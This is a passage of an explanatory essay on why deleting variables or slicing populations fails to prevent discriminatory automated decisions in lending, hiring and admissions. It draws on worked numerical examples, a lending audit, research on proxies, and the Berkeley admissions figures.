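# Ethical constraints and the choice of data in preventing discriminatory automated decisions

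## How a prediction becomes a discriminatory decision

An automated decision system uses records about many people to predict something about one person, and someone then uses the prediction to decide how to treat that person. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to decide whom to interview. In many American courts, a judge sees a computed risk score before deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The resulting decisions often differ greatly between social groups. A bank can refuse far more black applicants than white ones even when nobody there intends it and its predictions are about as accurate as its records allow.

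One common response is to change the data by deleting race, deleting postcodes that reveal race, collecting more records, or dividing the population differently. A rival view is that no change to the data is enough, because we cannot determine from data which differences in treatment are acceptable. On this view, somebody has to set a moral requirement first and build the system to satisfy it, and may have to accept lower profits or less accurate decisions for a while. To judge between these views, we need to know where in the system the discrimination arises, which is harder to identify than it seems.

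### From a table of people to a refused loan

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) describe in *Fairness and Machine Learning* how institutions turn a population into a table, with a row for each person and a column for each thing measured. Analysts fit a model, a formula that connects the columns to some outcome. The institution then takes what Barocas et al. call a "leap of faith" by assuming that a new applicant's unknown future will follow the pattern in the aggregate data.

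*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the choices involved in deciding whose records to include in the data. Repayment records exist only for people who received loans, so they leave out everyone whom past loan officers turned away. The records may also cover only formal banks, which understates the reliability of immigrant communities that borrowed and repaid informally. Those are defects of measurement, but other choices about data are openly moral. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and that rule rests on a view about how long a bankruptcy should count against someone. The blogger jefftk (2014), in *Prediction and Fairness*, asks whether a lender may still charge more after 20 years if people who once went bankrupt still default more often than others. More records would make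 the lender surer of the pattern but wouldn't settle whether it is fair to use it.

The target is the outcome that the builders train a model to predict. For a lender the natural target is default, which a bank can observe fairly well. Courts would like to know who will commit a crime, but they can observe only who gets arrested, so the builders of risk tools settle for predicting re-arrest. A group that the police watch more closely will then look more criminal than another group that offends at the same rate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces a statistical bias in the data on COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, to this choice of target. A target can also be accurate but too narrow. A college that admits students on their predicted grades has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the purpose of admission is to select students who will get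 good grades.

The prediction is usually a probability. *Classification*, a chapter of the Barocas textbook, describes the ideal version as a lookup table that gives, for every combination of column values, the share of people with that combination who had the outcome. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in a group. Calibration means that predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. In debates about fairness, this has to hold within each group. Calibration allows more than one ranking of people. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, one person can have a higher predicted value than another on one set of columns and a lower one on a different set. Both rankings can be correct, since each can accurately describe averages among people who have the same values in the chosen columns.

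A prediction affects the applicant only when a decision rule turns it into treatment. For a profit-seeking lender, the rule is a risk threshold determined by its gain on a repaid loan and its loss on a default. Take a lender that earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $800 on a default. At default risk p its expected profit is 200(1 − p) − 800p, which reaches zero at p = 0.2, so it approves anyone below 20%. The interactive demonstration in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, uses a lender that gains $300 and loses $700, so its break-even point is 30%. Given the same prediction of a 25% risk, this lender would approve an applicant whom the first would refuse. Both calculations count only the lender's gains and losses, and the usual way of scoring such decisions treats refusing a loan for education as no worse than refusing one for a holiday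 home.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe a whole decision system, not a prediction model. On their account, COMPAS creates no racial discrimination until judges act on its scores. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* gives a technical reason to take this distinction seriously, because it shows that applying a simple threshold to scores that perfectly satisfy a fairness requirement can produce decisions that violate it. Suppose every approved applicant has a correctly estimated default risk of either 5% or 15%, and most approved applicants in one group have a 5% risk while most in the other have a 15% risk. Approved applicants in the two groups will then default at different rates, even though every score is correct.

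The model can still contribute to discrimination, however, because a judge who receives only a number cannot see that re-arrest was used as a proxy for crime. Scantamburlo and colleagues partly concede this, since they say the model's builders have a duty to give the decision-maker whatever information is needed to consider fairness.

Finally, how people are treated depends on which options are available. Research on fair lending mostly considers only granting or refusing a loan, but a bank could also offer a longer loan at lower interest. A court worried that a defendant will miss a hearing could detain them, or it could send a text reminder and pay for childcare. A system can pass a mathematical test for distributing decisions evenly across groups even when, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, none of the available decisions was acceptable.

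### Statistical discrimination, prejudice and error

In everyday speech, discrimination suggests hostility, and economists also started from that idea. Gary Becker's 1957 theory concerns employers who have a distaste for some group. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) proposed a mechanism that needs no distaste. Phelps imagines a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule to eat anywhere but the hotel. The hotel's food would sometimes have been better, but the rule is rational if finding out takes too much effort and the traveller believes the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time. When it costs too much to learn how good an applicant is, an employer may use skin colour or sex in the same way, as a substitute for information that nobody collected. This is called statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently, without prejudice,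 because of what is true of their group on average.

The arithmetic is short. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set it out for an employer who sees a worker's group and an imperfect test score:

expected skill = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w on the test score is the variance of skill within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's error. A noisier test therefore gets less weight, and the group average gets more. If w is one half and the two groups average 60 and 50, two applicants who both score 70 have predicted skills of 65 and 60, and the second earns less for the same test performance.

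Applicants with the same score can receive different predictions even when their groups have the same average. Suppose both groups average 50, but the test is less reliable for the second, so that w, the weight on the test score, is a half for the first group and a quarter for the second. An applicant who scores 70 is then predicted to be at 60 in the first group and 55 in the second, while one who scores 30 is predicted to be at 40 in the first and 45 in the second. Compared with first-group applicants who have the same scores, strong candidates from the second group are at a disadvantage and weak ones benefit.

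Every worker in this model receives a wage equal to expected productivity. Fang and Moro report a narrow definition of "economic discrimination" that covers only unequal pay for workers with the same expected productivity, so it excludes this case. The applicant who scored 70 but was predicted to perform at 60 might still consider the result discriminatory. Phelps wrote, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," and he thought it no less important for policy to counter.

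Kenneth Arrow's 1973 paper, usually cited alongside Phelps's, starts with identical groups and shows how employers' beliefs can create the difference that Phelps takes as given. Workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers have to pay to find out who is skilled. Suppose each test costs $100. If half of a group has the skill, an employer spends an average of $200 on tests for each skilled worker it finds. If only a tenth has it, the employer spends $1,000, and the group's skilled members earn less as a result. Fewer people in the group then find training worth paying for, and the employers' low expectation comes true. In Arrow's model, an accurate prediction is partly a result of people having acted on it, whereas in Phelps's basic model it only reflects an existing difference. An analyst cannot tell which of the two is happening from a data set that records only the outcome.

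*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) treats an incorrect prediction as a different kind of harm from unequal treatment on grounds such as race or sex. It adds that patterns that hold in the majority can fail within a minority, whose members may therefore suffer more mistakes. The two harms overlap in practice, but they are worth separating because their remedies differ. More and better records can reduce error, and a more precise test also reduces the influence of the group average, since w rises towards one. But if the groups actually differ on the target, a perfect model reproduces that difference in full, so, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* stresses, training on representative data does not protect against disparate impact.

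In US law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact if it burdens a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or morality restricts as a basis for such treatment. The employer in Phelps's model who marks down a test score because of skin colour engages in disparate treatment, even if the group average is accurate. An employer who ignores skin colour but relies on something correlated with it may instead cause disparate impact.

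### Slicing by column and slicing by row

Data slicing means trying to remove discrimination by choosing which variables a model may use or which groups of people the data are divided into. Choosing variables means choosing columns of the table, and choosing groups means choosing rows. These are different operations, though people confuse them.

The choice of columns limits what the model can take into account about an individual. A model is called blind if it excludes the protected attribute and aware if it includes it. Excluding the attribute leaves every proxy in place. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about the protected attribute, and a large dataset usually contains many of them.

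The choice of rows determines which people are compared. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) uses age as an example. American credit law forbids age discrimination, but an analyst checking a lending model must decide whether to compare single years of age or a few broad bands, and where to divide them. People under 30 may do as well as people over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. A system can also treat men and women alike, and black and white applicants alike, but still show a large gap between black women and white men. The number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes combined, and soon each subgroup has too few people for a reliable comparison.

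O'Reilly's *The problem with building a “fair” system* compares building a fair system to dividing a cake between two children with micrometers and scales. With more precise cuts, an adult can defend the division as fair, but the children keep arguing because they disagree about the icing.

The two kinds of slicing can also conflict. Regoli and colleagues imagine a team that builds a tool for ranking job applicants and takes care over gender and nationality. Their manager then points out that they do not know how the tool treats people of different religions or political opinions, since the file has no columns for these. An organisation that never records an attribute, rather than just removing it from the model, cannot group people by that attribute to check whether ignoring it prevented discrimination.

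### Three claims to test

An ethical constraint is a moral requirement that someone fixes before optimisation and that limits the decisions a system may make even when breaking it would pay. The view that such a constraint has to come first contains three claims, and they can stand or fall separately:

1. Choosing data, by column or by row, does not secure fairness.
2. Someone therefore has to commit to an ethical constraint before building the system, and build within it.
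3. Keeping the commitment may reduce short-run efficiency, meaning profit, accuracy or harm avoided, measured on the present population before anyone's behaviour changes.

The claim about data would be wrong if some choice of columns and groups reliably removed every difference in treatment that anyone had good reason to object to. Regoli and colleagues think there is no hope of finding one. They call the demand for fair algorithms "nearly meaningless" until a society makes several non-technical choices, starting with which attributes to protect.

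The ethical commitment does not necessarily have to be a limit on the system. jefftk recoils from charging people more because of their race, but suspects that restricting prediction does more harm than good overall, and would rather allow prediction and reduce inequality through taxes and transfers, provided the transfers actually happen. Under this proposal, the ethical commitment would be met through taxes and transfers rather than by the lender.

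*Designing equitable algorithms* argues that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for the marginalised groups they are meant to help, and can leave every group worse off. If that is right, describing their effect as a temporary loss of efficiency understates the problem, and the choice of constraint matters a great deal.

### A lender with two districts

In an invented case that illustrates these disputes, the lender earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $800 on a default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 20%. It has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and group membership is a protected attribute. The applicants live in two districts.

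| | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Default rate | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 800 | 200 | 10% | $100 |
| District 2 | 200 | 800 | 25% | −$50 |

Within each district, A and B applicants default at the same rate. Their overall default rates are 13% for A and 22% for B because the groups tend to live in different districts.

Nobody at the lender is hostile to group B. The lender uses a blind model, which is given each person's district but not their group. District is a proxy for group, because guessing that everyone in district 1 belongs to A and everyone in district 2 belongs to B would be right 80% of the time. The model assigns a risk of 10% to everyone in district 1 and 25% to everyone in district 2, and it is calibrated within both groups.

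With a threshold of 20%, the lender approves district 1 and refuses district 2, so it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Of its 1,000 borrowers, 900 repay and 100 default, so it earns 900 × $200 − 100 × $800, or $100,000.

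## Why deleting variables does not remove discrimination

The lender with two districts approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Its model already excludes group membership. If the lender also deletes the district, the model cannot tell applicants apart and gives all 2,000 of them the average default risk, 17.5%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the lender approves everyone, which closes the gap between the groups but halves the profit. Of the 2,000 borrowers, 1,650 repay and 350 default, so the lender earns 1,650 × $200 − 350 × $800, or $50,000.

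Even this equality is partly luck. If 35% of borrowers in district 2 defaulted, the average risk would be 22.5%, and a lender that knew only the average would refuse everyone, including the 200 members of group B in district 1 whom it used to approve.

The equality is also easily lost, because the lender can recover most of the lost profit by using any permitted variable that tracks the district. Suppose each district has its own supermarket, and 95% of the people in each district shop at the local one, whichever group they belong to. Customers of the two shops then default at rates of about 11% and 24%. With this variable, the lender approves 77% of group A and 23% of group B and earns $92,500. An analyst could add the supermarket simply because it improves the predictions, without looking for a substitute for the district.

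Variables that are useful for prediction usually correlate with group membership, since groups differ in things like income and where they live. A flexible model can combine the remaining variables into a substitute for a deleted one. Deletion therefore doesn't guarantee equal outcomes or, less intuitively, accurate predictions for each group.

### Redundant encoding

*Wrong side of the tracks* (DeDeo, 2015) takes its name from an American idiom. Which side of a railway line a person lives on is harmless information in itself, but in many towns it reveals their class or race. DeDeo's less obvious example is a scholarship fund that wants to support the students most likely to graduate. Physical fitness might improve its predictions because training takes persistence. But fit students may also have grown up near a playground, which suggests a wealthier family with better connections to jobs.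 The fund could therefore select for wealth while believing it was selecting for persistence.

Redundant encoding means that the information in a deleted column is also present in the remaining columns, though no single one has to contain much of it. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and a set of yes-or-no facts, each of which independently identifies a person's group correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote among 11 of these facts is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 of them about 98%. Real variables overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but some lenders use thousands of them.

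*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) measured how closely the inputs to a model with 90 inputs were associated with race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest single input scored 0.73, while a combination of 58 inputs scored 0.85. When any one variable was exempted from the search because its use was considered justified, related variables still formed a proxy that was nearly as strong.

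*The Input Fallacy* (2022), by the law professor Gillis, gives the most detailed demonstration for lending. Gillis built a simulated mortgage lender from the Boston Federal Reserve's records of mortgage applications, with more than 40 variables for each borrower. She trained its model on 2,000 borrowers and applied it to another 2,000. She simulated the defaults by modelling which applications lenders had turned down and scaling the results to published default rates, so her findings about default illustrate how the methods behave and are not estimates of real defaults.

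Gillis tests for redundant encoding by measuring how well the other variables predict a protected attribute. She removed age from the data and used the rest to predict whether a borrower was older than the local median. The predictions had an area under the curve of 0.84, which means that if we randomly pick one borrower above the median and one below it, the older one gets the higher score 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The area under the curve for marital status was 0.9. Gillis considers these results a lower bound because her data consist mostly of traditional mortgage variables and leave out the shopping and payment records that newer lenders buy.

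A model that predicts default will use what its other columns reveal about marital status only if marital status helps to predict default. Gillis distinguishes two reasons why it might. One is statistical discrimination, where the attribute stands in for something else, such as wealth, and better information about wealth would make it unnecessary. The other is that the attribute itself affects the outcome, as age may affect future income. In that case, more data only helps the model reconstruct the attribute, until it makes the same predictions as a model that was given the attribute directly. Deletion is therefore least effective where the law forbids the use of an attribute that itself affects the outcome.

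A loan officer who has met an applicant cannot forget the applicant's race, but an engineer can leave the race column out of a model's data, and an inspector can confirm that it is missing. This rules out the crude case in which the model weights race directly. The inspector still cannot tell from the missing column whether the model's other inputs act as proxies for race.

The inspector also cannot always detect discrimination by changing only the protected attribute and checking whether the decision changes. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine a country where only women may take a three-month parental leave, and an employer who refuses a bonus to every woman. To show that a woman who took the leave was refused the bonus because of her sex, the inspector would have to compare her with an otherwise identical man,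 but no man can have taken the leave. Cooper and Bousdira propose looking instead for an explanation that is sufficient for the decision and doesn't mention a protected attribute. In this case there is none, so the decision counts as unfair.

### Omitted-variable bias

Deleting one variable also changes the weight a model gives to the others. This is not a problem in the original lender example, because both groups default at the same rate within each district. Suppose instead that group B defaults 5 percentage points more often than group A in the same district, perhaps because fewer of its members have relatives who can cover a missed payment. The number of applicants of each kind stays the same.

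| | Group A default rate | Group B default rate | Blind model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 9% | 14% | 10% |
| District 2 | 21% | 26% | 25% |

Within either group, risk is 12 points higher in district 2 than in district 1. The blind model puts the difference at 15 points. The extra 3 points arise because group B makes up 80% of applicants in district 2 but only 20% in district 1. This is a difference in share of 0.6, and 0.6 × 5 = 3.

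The same arithmetic holds for linear models in general. Let the outcome depend on a permitted variable with weight b and on a deleted variable with weight c, and let d be the average rise in the deleted variable when the permitted one rises by one unit. A model without the deleted variable then gives the permitted one this weight:

weight in the blind model = b + c × d

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. In the example, b is 12, c is 5 and d is 0.6.

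The blind model is now wrong about both groups. It predicts an average default rate of 22% for group B, whose actual rate is 23.6%, and 13% for group A, whose actual rate is 11.4%. The error is largest for people who live among the other group. A member of group A in district 2 has a default risk of 21% but gets a score of 25%, in effect because most of their neighbours belong to group B.

Here the blind model is too lenient towards group B, but a blind model can also be too harsh on a group. In another of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally common among white and minority borrowers, and abler people default less. The lender can't observe ability, so it uses college attendance instead, but colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A minority borrower who didn't attend college is therefore abler, on average, than a white borrower who didn't. A blind model has to treat non-attendance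 the same way for both, so it overstates the minority borrower's risk. When Gillis added race to the model's inputs, the predicted risks of the two groups moved closer together.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports a larger effect in a simulation of college admissions. It compares ways of selecting students while keeping the share who would go on to earn a grade average below 2.75 at 14%. With a model blind to race, 7% of admitted students were black. With a model that used race, 19% were, without increasing the share with low grades. Adjusting every high-school predictor beforehand so that black and white applicants had the same average raised the figure only to 11%. The blind model had placed some black applicants in the second-riskiest tenth whom the aware model correctly placed in the safest tenth. Equalising averages doesn't fix this, because the same grade or test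 score can still predict different things for different groups.

### What counts as a proxy

The analysts could also have deleted the proxies, but they would have needed a rule for deciding which variables are proxies. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the rules that researchers have proposed and concludes that no single one is correct.

The loosest rule treats any variable that correlates with the protected attribute as a proxy. This includes nearly every variable, even ones that seem harmless. A genetic test for the sickle-cell trait correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell disease is plainly interested in the gene. Whether a variable counts as a proxy also depends on the population examined. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool sold worldwide that uses a variable with no correlation with race in the world as a whole, a strong correlation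 in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta.

A stricter rule requires the proxy and the attribute to predict each other. If a gym has separate changing rooms for men and women, the room a person uses is a proxy for sex under this rule. Their locker number is not, because sex doesn't predict the number, even though the number predicts sex. Under another rule, a proxy is a variable that the protected attribute causes. Tschantz thinks this leaves out obvious cases. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to collect shopping trolleys. Good health leads to both willingness and low medical costs, but neither of these causes the other.

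Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, judge whether a variable is a proxy for a protected attribute by whether it loses predictive power once the model also includes that attribute. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for gene variants linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. On their account it probably isn't a proxy for race, even though most of those paying the higher price are black, because membership would predict claims equally well among people of the same race.

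Whether the lender's district variable counts as a proxy depends on the rule. Under the correlation rule, the district is a proxy, and so is income wherever the groups' incomes differ. Under Prince and Schwarcz's rule, the district in the original example isn't a proxy, because it predicts default equally well within each group. A lender could satisfy their rule and still approve 80% of one group and 20% of the other. In the version with omitted-variable bias, the district is partly a proxy, because 3 of its 15 points reflect group membership. Gillis doubts that analysts can usually separate that part from the rest for a real variable, because nobody has a complete account of what causes default.

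Gillis tested the correlation rule on a simulated lender by deleting race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority borrowers shrank but did not close. Part of the reduction came from having fewer variables, which pushes everyone's prediction towards the average. Gillis also argues that intuition is a bad guide to which variables are proxies, and says that ordinary mortgage variables identified black borrowers more accurately than postcode areas did. But the accuracy figures in her article contradict this (0.79 for the mortgage variables and 0.86 for the postcode areas), so the comparison is weak evidence. Prince and Schwarcz reach a similar conclusion by reasoning about how the models work. They argue that if a protected attribute predicts the outcome and the law forbids the obvious substitutes, a model trained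 for accuracy will use less obvious ones.

A stricter approach lets a model use only variables that someone has approved in advance. Prince and Schwarcz list this among the strategies that might work, but they doubt that many people would consider access to loans important enough to justify such a sweeping change. Gillis tested a version limited to traditional inputs such as income, debt relative to income and the terms of the loan. The predictions became less accurate, and traditional inputs can serve as proxies too. The restriction would also most affect people whom those inputs describe poorly. About 11% of American adults have no credit record, and another 8.3% have one too thin or too old to score.

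Some supporters of approved lists would choose the variables from an economic model of debt repayment that includes income, wealth and living costs. Gillis replies that such models are incomplete. For example, research on small loans in developing countries suggests that people who make repayments in public may default less because they care about their reputation, and a list based on household finances would omit this factor.

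### An audit of 79,251 loans

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines a real lender. The lender is a large American online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement and excludes race and gender from its model. It gave the researchers the repayment records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and all the variables behind its risk estimates, which outside researchers rarely get.

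The test compares the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender sets interest rates that correctly reflect risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return. A group has paid too much for its level of risk if its loans earn more than other groups' loans, and too little if they earn less. Default rates would be a poor test because they can differ between groups even when every score is correct.

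| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

So the platform undercharged black borrowers and men relative to their risk, and overcharged women. Coots and colleagues checked two innocent explanations for the gaps in returns. The first was that a cautious lender might accept lower returns on safer loans, but black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform was aiming for higher returns from them. The second was that black borrowers and men might have been better at shopping around for cheap offers. The gaps remained when the researchers used a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

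The most likely explanation is that the blind model's risk estimates are wrong for some groups. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a blind model on the same variables. That model underestimated risk for black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women, while its estimates for the other groups were about right. The platform's prices show the same pattern. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

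Omitted-variable bias would produce this if the permitted variables leave out something that differs between groups. Coots and colleagues suggest that access to friends and family who can help in a crisis may be one such thing, but they say the true cause is hard to identify.

They then trained an aware model, which gave accurate risk estimates for every group. Compared with the blind model, it would change the platform's decisions as follows:

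| | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | −3 percentage points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 | roughly none |
| Women | +1.5 | roughly none |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |

The correction would give women more loans and black applicants fewer loans on worse terms. Someone who objects to the blind model because it overcharges women relative to their risk has to accept, by the same reasoning, that it undercharges black borrowers. Anyone who wants to correct only the first error needs a reason other than accuracy, such as the history of lending discrimination against black Americans, and the audit can't provide one. In any case, American fair lending law forbids the aware model.

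The two models also differ little in overall accuracy. The area under the curve was 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware one, a difference well within the margin of error. A lender that checked only this figure would conclude that race and gender didn't matter to its model.

The audit covers only one company, but the researchers cite other studies that found errors in the same direction in consumer credit scores, for black borrowers and for women. The audit also leaves out people whom the platform wrongly refused, because only borrowers generate profits. The platform inferred race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names, and the researchers think this may make the racial gaps look smaller than they are.

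Together, the admissions simulation and the audit show why a general rule about deleting variables is hard to defend. Including race in the model raised the black share of admitted students in the simulation, because the permitted variables made black applicants look worse than they were. In the audit, including race would reduce black borrowers' approvals, because the permitted variables made them look better than they were. Nobody can tell which effect to expect without examining data that include the protected attribute.

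### Removing only the borrowed predictive power

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a compromise in 2011, and Prince and Schwarcz recommend it as a promising way to remove proxy effects. Analysts first train the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other variables do not serve as proxies for it. When they apply the model to real people, they replace everyone's value for the attribute with the population average. Other writers call this approach orthogonalising the inputs.

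In the lender example with omitted-variable bias, the model trained with group membership starts from a risk of 9% and adds 12 points for living in district 2 and 5 points for belonging to group B. Half of all applicants belong to group B, so at the second step the lender replaces each applicant's group term with the average, 2.5 points. The predictions become 11.5% in district 1 and 23.5% in district 2, and the district effect no longer includes the 3 points that came from omitting group membership. If the lender had dropped the group term instead, the predictions would have been 9% and 21%. These average 15%, below the true default rate of 17.5%, so the lender would have underestimated its losses.

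The lender's decisions stay the same. District 1 is still below the 20% threshold and district 2 is still above it, so approvals remain at 80% and 20%. The model also becomes less accurate about each group as a whole. Its average predicted default rate for group B is now 21.1%, further from the true 23.6% than the blind model's 22%. But people who live among the other group get better estimates. A member of group A in district 2, whose true risk is 21%, now gets a score of 23.5% instead of 25%. The method is fair in the sense that nobody's district counts against them because of the group most of its residents belong to, but whether that is the right sense of fairness is a moral question.

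Gillis (2024) argues in *Orthogonalizing Inputs* that the method is unreliable even by its own standards, because it assumes that the first step correctly measures how much of the prediction is due to the protected attribute. She tested this assumption on American mortgage data and German credit data with a lasso, a common technique that penalises large weights and so gives many variables a weight of exactly zero. When several variables carry similar information, a lasso may keep one and discard the rest, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps. In her tests, the weights on race and sex varied from one fitted model to the next, which led to meaningful differences in how the resulting models treated people and in the gaps between groups.

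In the lender's case, a lasso might give group membership no weight and assign all 15 points to the district. The averaging step would then change nothing. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021) briefly states her deeper objection, that a prediction model's weights don't describe how the world works. Training selects whatever weights predict well, and many different sets of weights can predict about equally well. This objection is strong for models with many overlapping variables, but much weaker for a simple regression with a few inputs and plenty of data, where the weights are stable.

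Prince and Schwarcz also acknowledge practical problems. Firms would have to collect information that the law bars them from using, and a firm that learned how well the attribute predicts might be tempted to use it deliberately. A court might also decide that the first step is itself discrimination.

DeDeo's more drastic correction adjusts a model's outputs to remove their correlation with the protected attribute, while losing as little predictive information as possible. This equalises the groups' average predictions. But the calculation again needs the attribute, and DeDeo acknowledges that people may or may not want equal outcomes in a given case.

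### Text has no column to delete

All these methods assume a table with a race column that someone can find and remove. But employers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read and rank job applications. A résumé is free text, and the usual way to anonymize it is to black out the name and other personal details.

Names can lead to discrimination, which is a good reason to hide them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with identical résumés and black-sounding names. It also cites a 2024 audit in which automated résumé searches favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. Removing names removes this signal of race, but other signals remain.

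Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much résumés reveal about ethnicity and gender when names are left out. They wrote 100 neutral résumés suited to jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 nameless variants, which differed only in details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Each variant's details suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Language models recovered both attributes with high accuracy. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities gave clues to gender. The models also favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking a model to explain its choices may have made the bias worse.

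The evidence that these models can infer group membership is stronger than the evidence about how much they discriminate as a result. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of nine models and 620 résumés, warns that audits can mistake quirks of the test for bias. For instance, a model may prefer a résumé because of its position in the prompt, and an audit that doesn't check for this could report a group preference that doesn't exist. The study also notes that earlier work removed clues to group membership in a fixed order, with language last, so it never measured what the other clues reveal by themselves.

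An employer could black out languages and hobbies as well, but a second language is a qualification for many jobs. In some languages, grammar can also reveal an applicant's sex. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines anonymised résumés in German, where the ordinary word for a teacher is *Lehrer* for a man and *Lehrerin* for a woman. To hide a German applicant's sex, an employer would have to rewrite job titles as well as remove the name. Earlier studies, most of them in English, disagree about how well anonymisation works.

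## Why no division of the population settles what is fair

An auditor can divide people into groups and compare how the system treats them, instead of hiding columns from the model. The auditor must first choose which groups to compare and on what rate. The data don't determine either choice, and each can change the verdict.

### One applicant, several risks

In the original version of the lender example, members of group B default at a rate of 22%, residents of district 2 at 25%, and all applicants together at 17.5%. The lender approves anyone whose rate is below 20%. It would therefore approve a member of B who lives in district 2 if it used the rate for all applicants, but refuse them if it used the rate for B or for district 2. All three rates are correct. This is an example of the reference class problem, in which one person belongs to many groups with different rates and someone has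 to decide which group's rate applies.

Using the narrowest group available doesn't settle the question, because small groups give unreliable default rates and the narrowest group contains only the applicant, whose repayment record doesn't exist yet. Members of B who live in district 2 default at 25%, but the lender could divide them further. Only 5% of the people in district 2 shop at the other district's supermarket, which leaves 40 applicants who belong to B, live in district 2 and shop there. If their true risk is 25%, we'd expect 10 of them to default. If only 7 happen to default, the observed rate is 17.5%, and the lender starts approving people like them because of chance.

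Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies this problem to risk scores, which are often said to mean the same thing for everyone if they are calibrated within groups. Hu imagines Emily, a white woman aged 20 to whom a tool gives a score of 8, supposedly a risk of 80%. Among people with this score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. The tool is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex, so someone who knows only that it is calibrated by race doesn't know what Emily's score means.

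Every imperfect model is miscalibrated for some group because, as Hu points out, we can always put the people it got wrong into a group of their own. Nobody would demand calibration within such an artificial group. But once we exclude some groups as artificial, we need a reason for keeping the others.

### The Berkeley admissions figures

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments:

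| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, yet the six together admitted women at a much lower rate. About half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

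To allow for this, we can ask what would have happened if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions. The University of Pennsylvania page gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, using the proportions for all applicants together. But we could equally use the proportions in which women applied, and then both rates are 30%. So the same table can show a gap of 15 points against women, a gap of 4 points against men, or no gap.

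Dividing by department makes sense if the question is whether admissions committees preferred men, but less sense if the question is whether women had a fair chance of graduate education. A university influences how many places each department has, and schools may have steered girls away from the subjects with the most places, but the table has no information about either.

The lender can defend itself in the same way. It approves everyone in district 1 and refuses everyone in district 2, so the gap between the groups disappears when applicants are divided by district. Someone who considers the district a legitimate basis for lending will accept that defence, but someone who knows that landlords used to keep members of B out of district 1 may not.

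### Fair on each attribute, unfair on combinations

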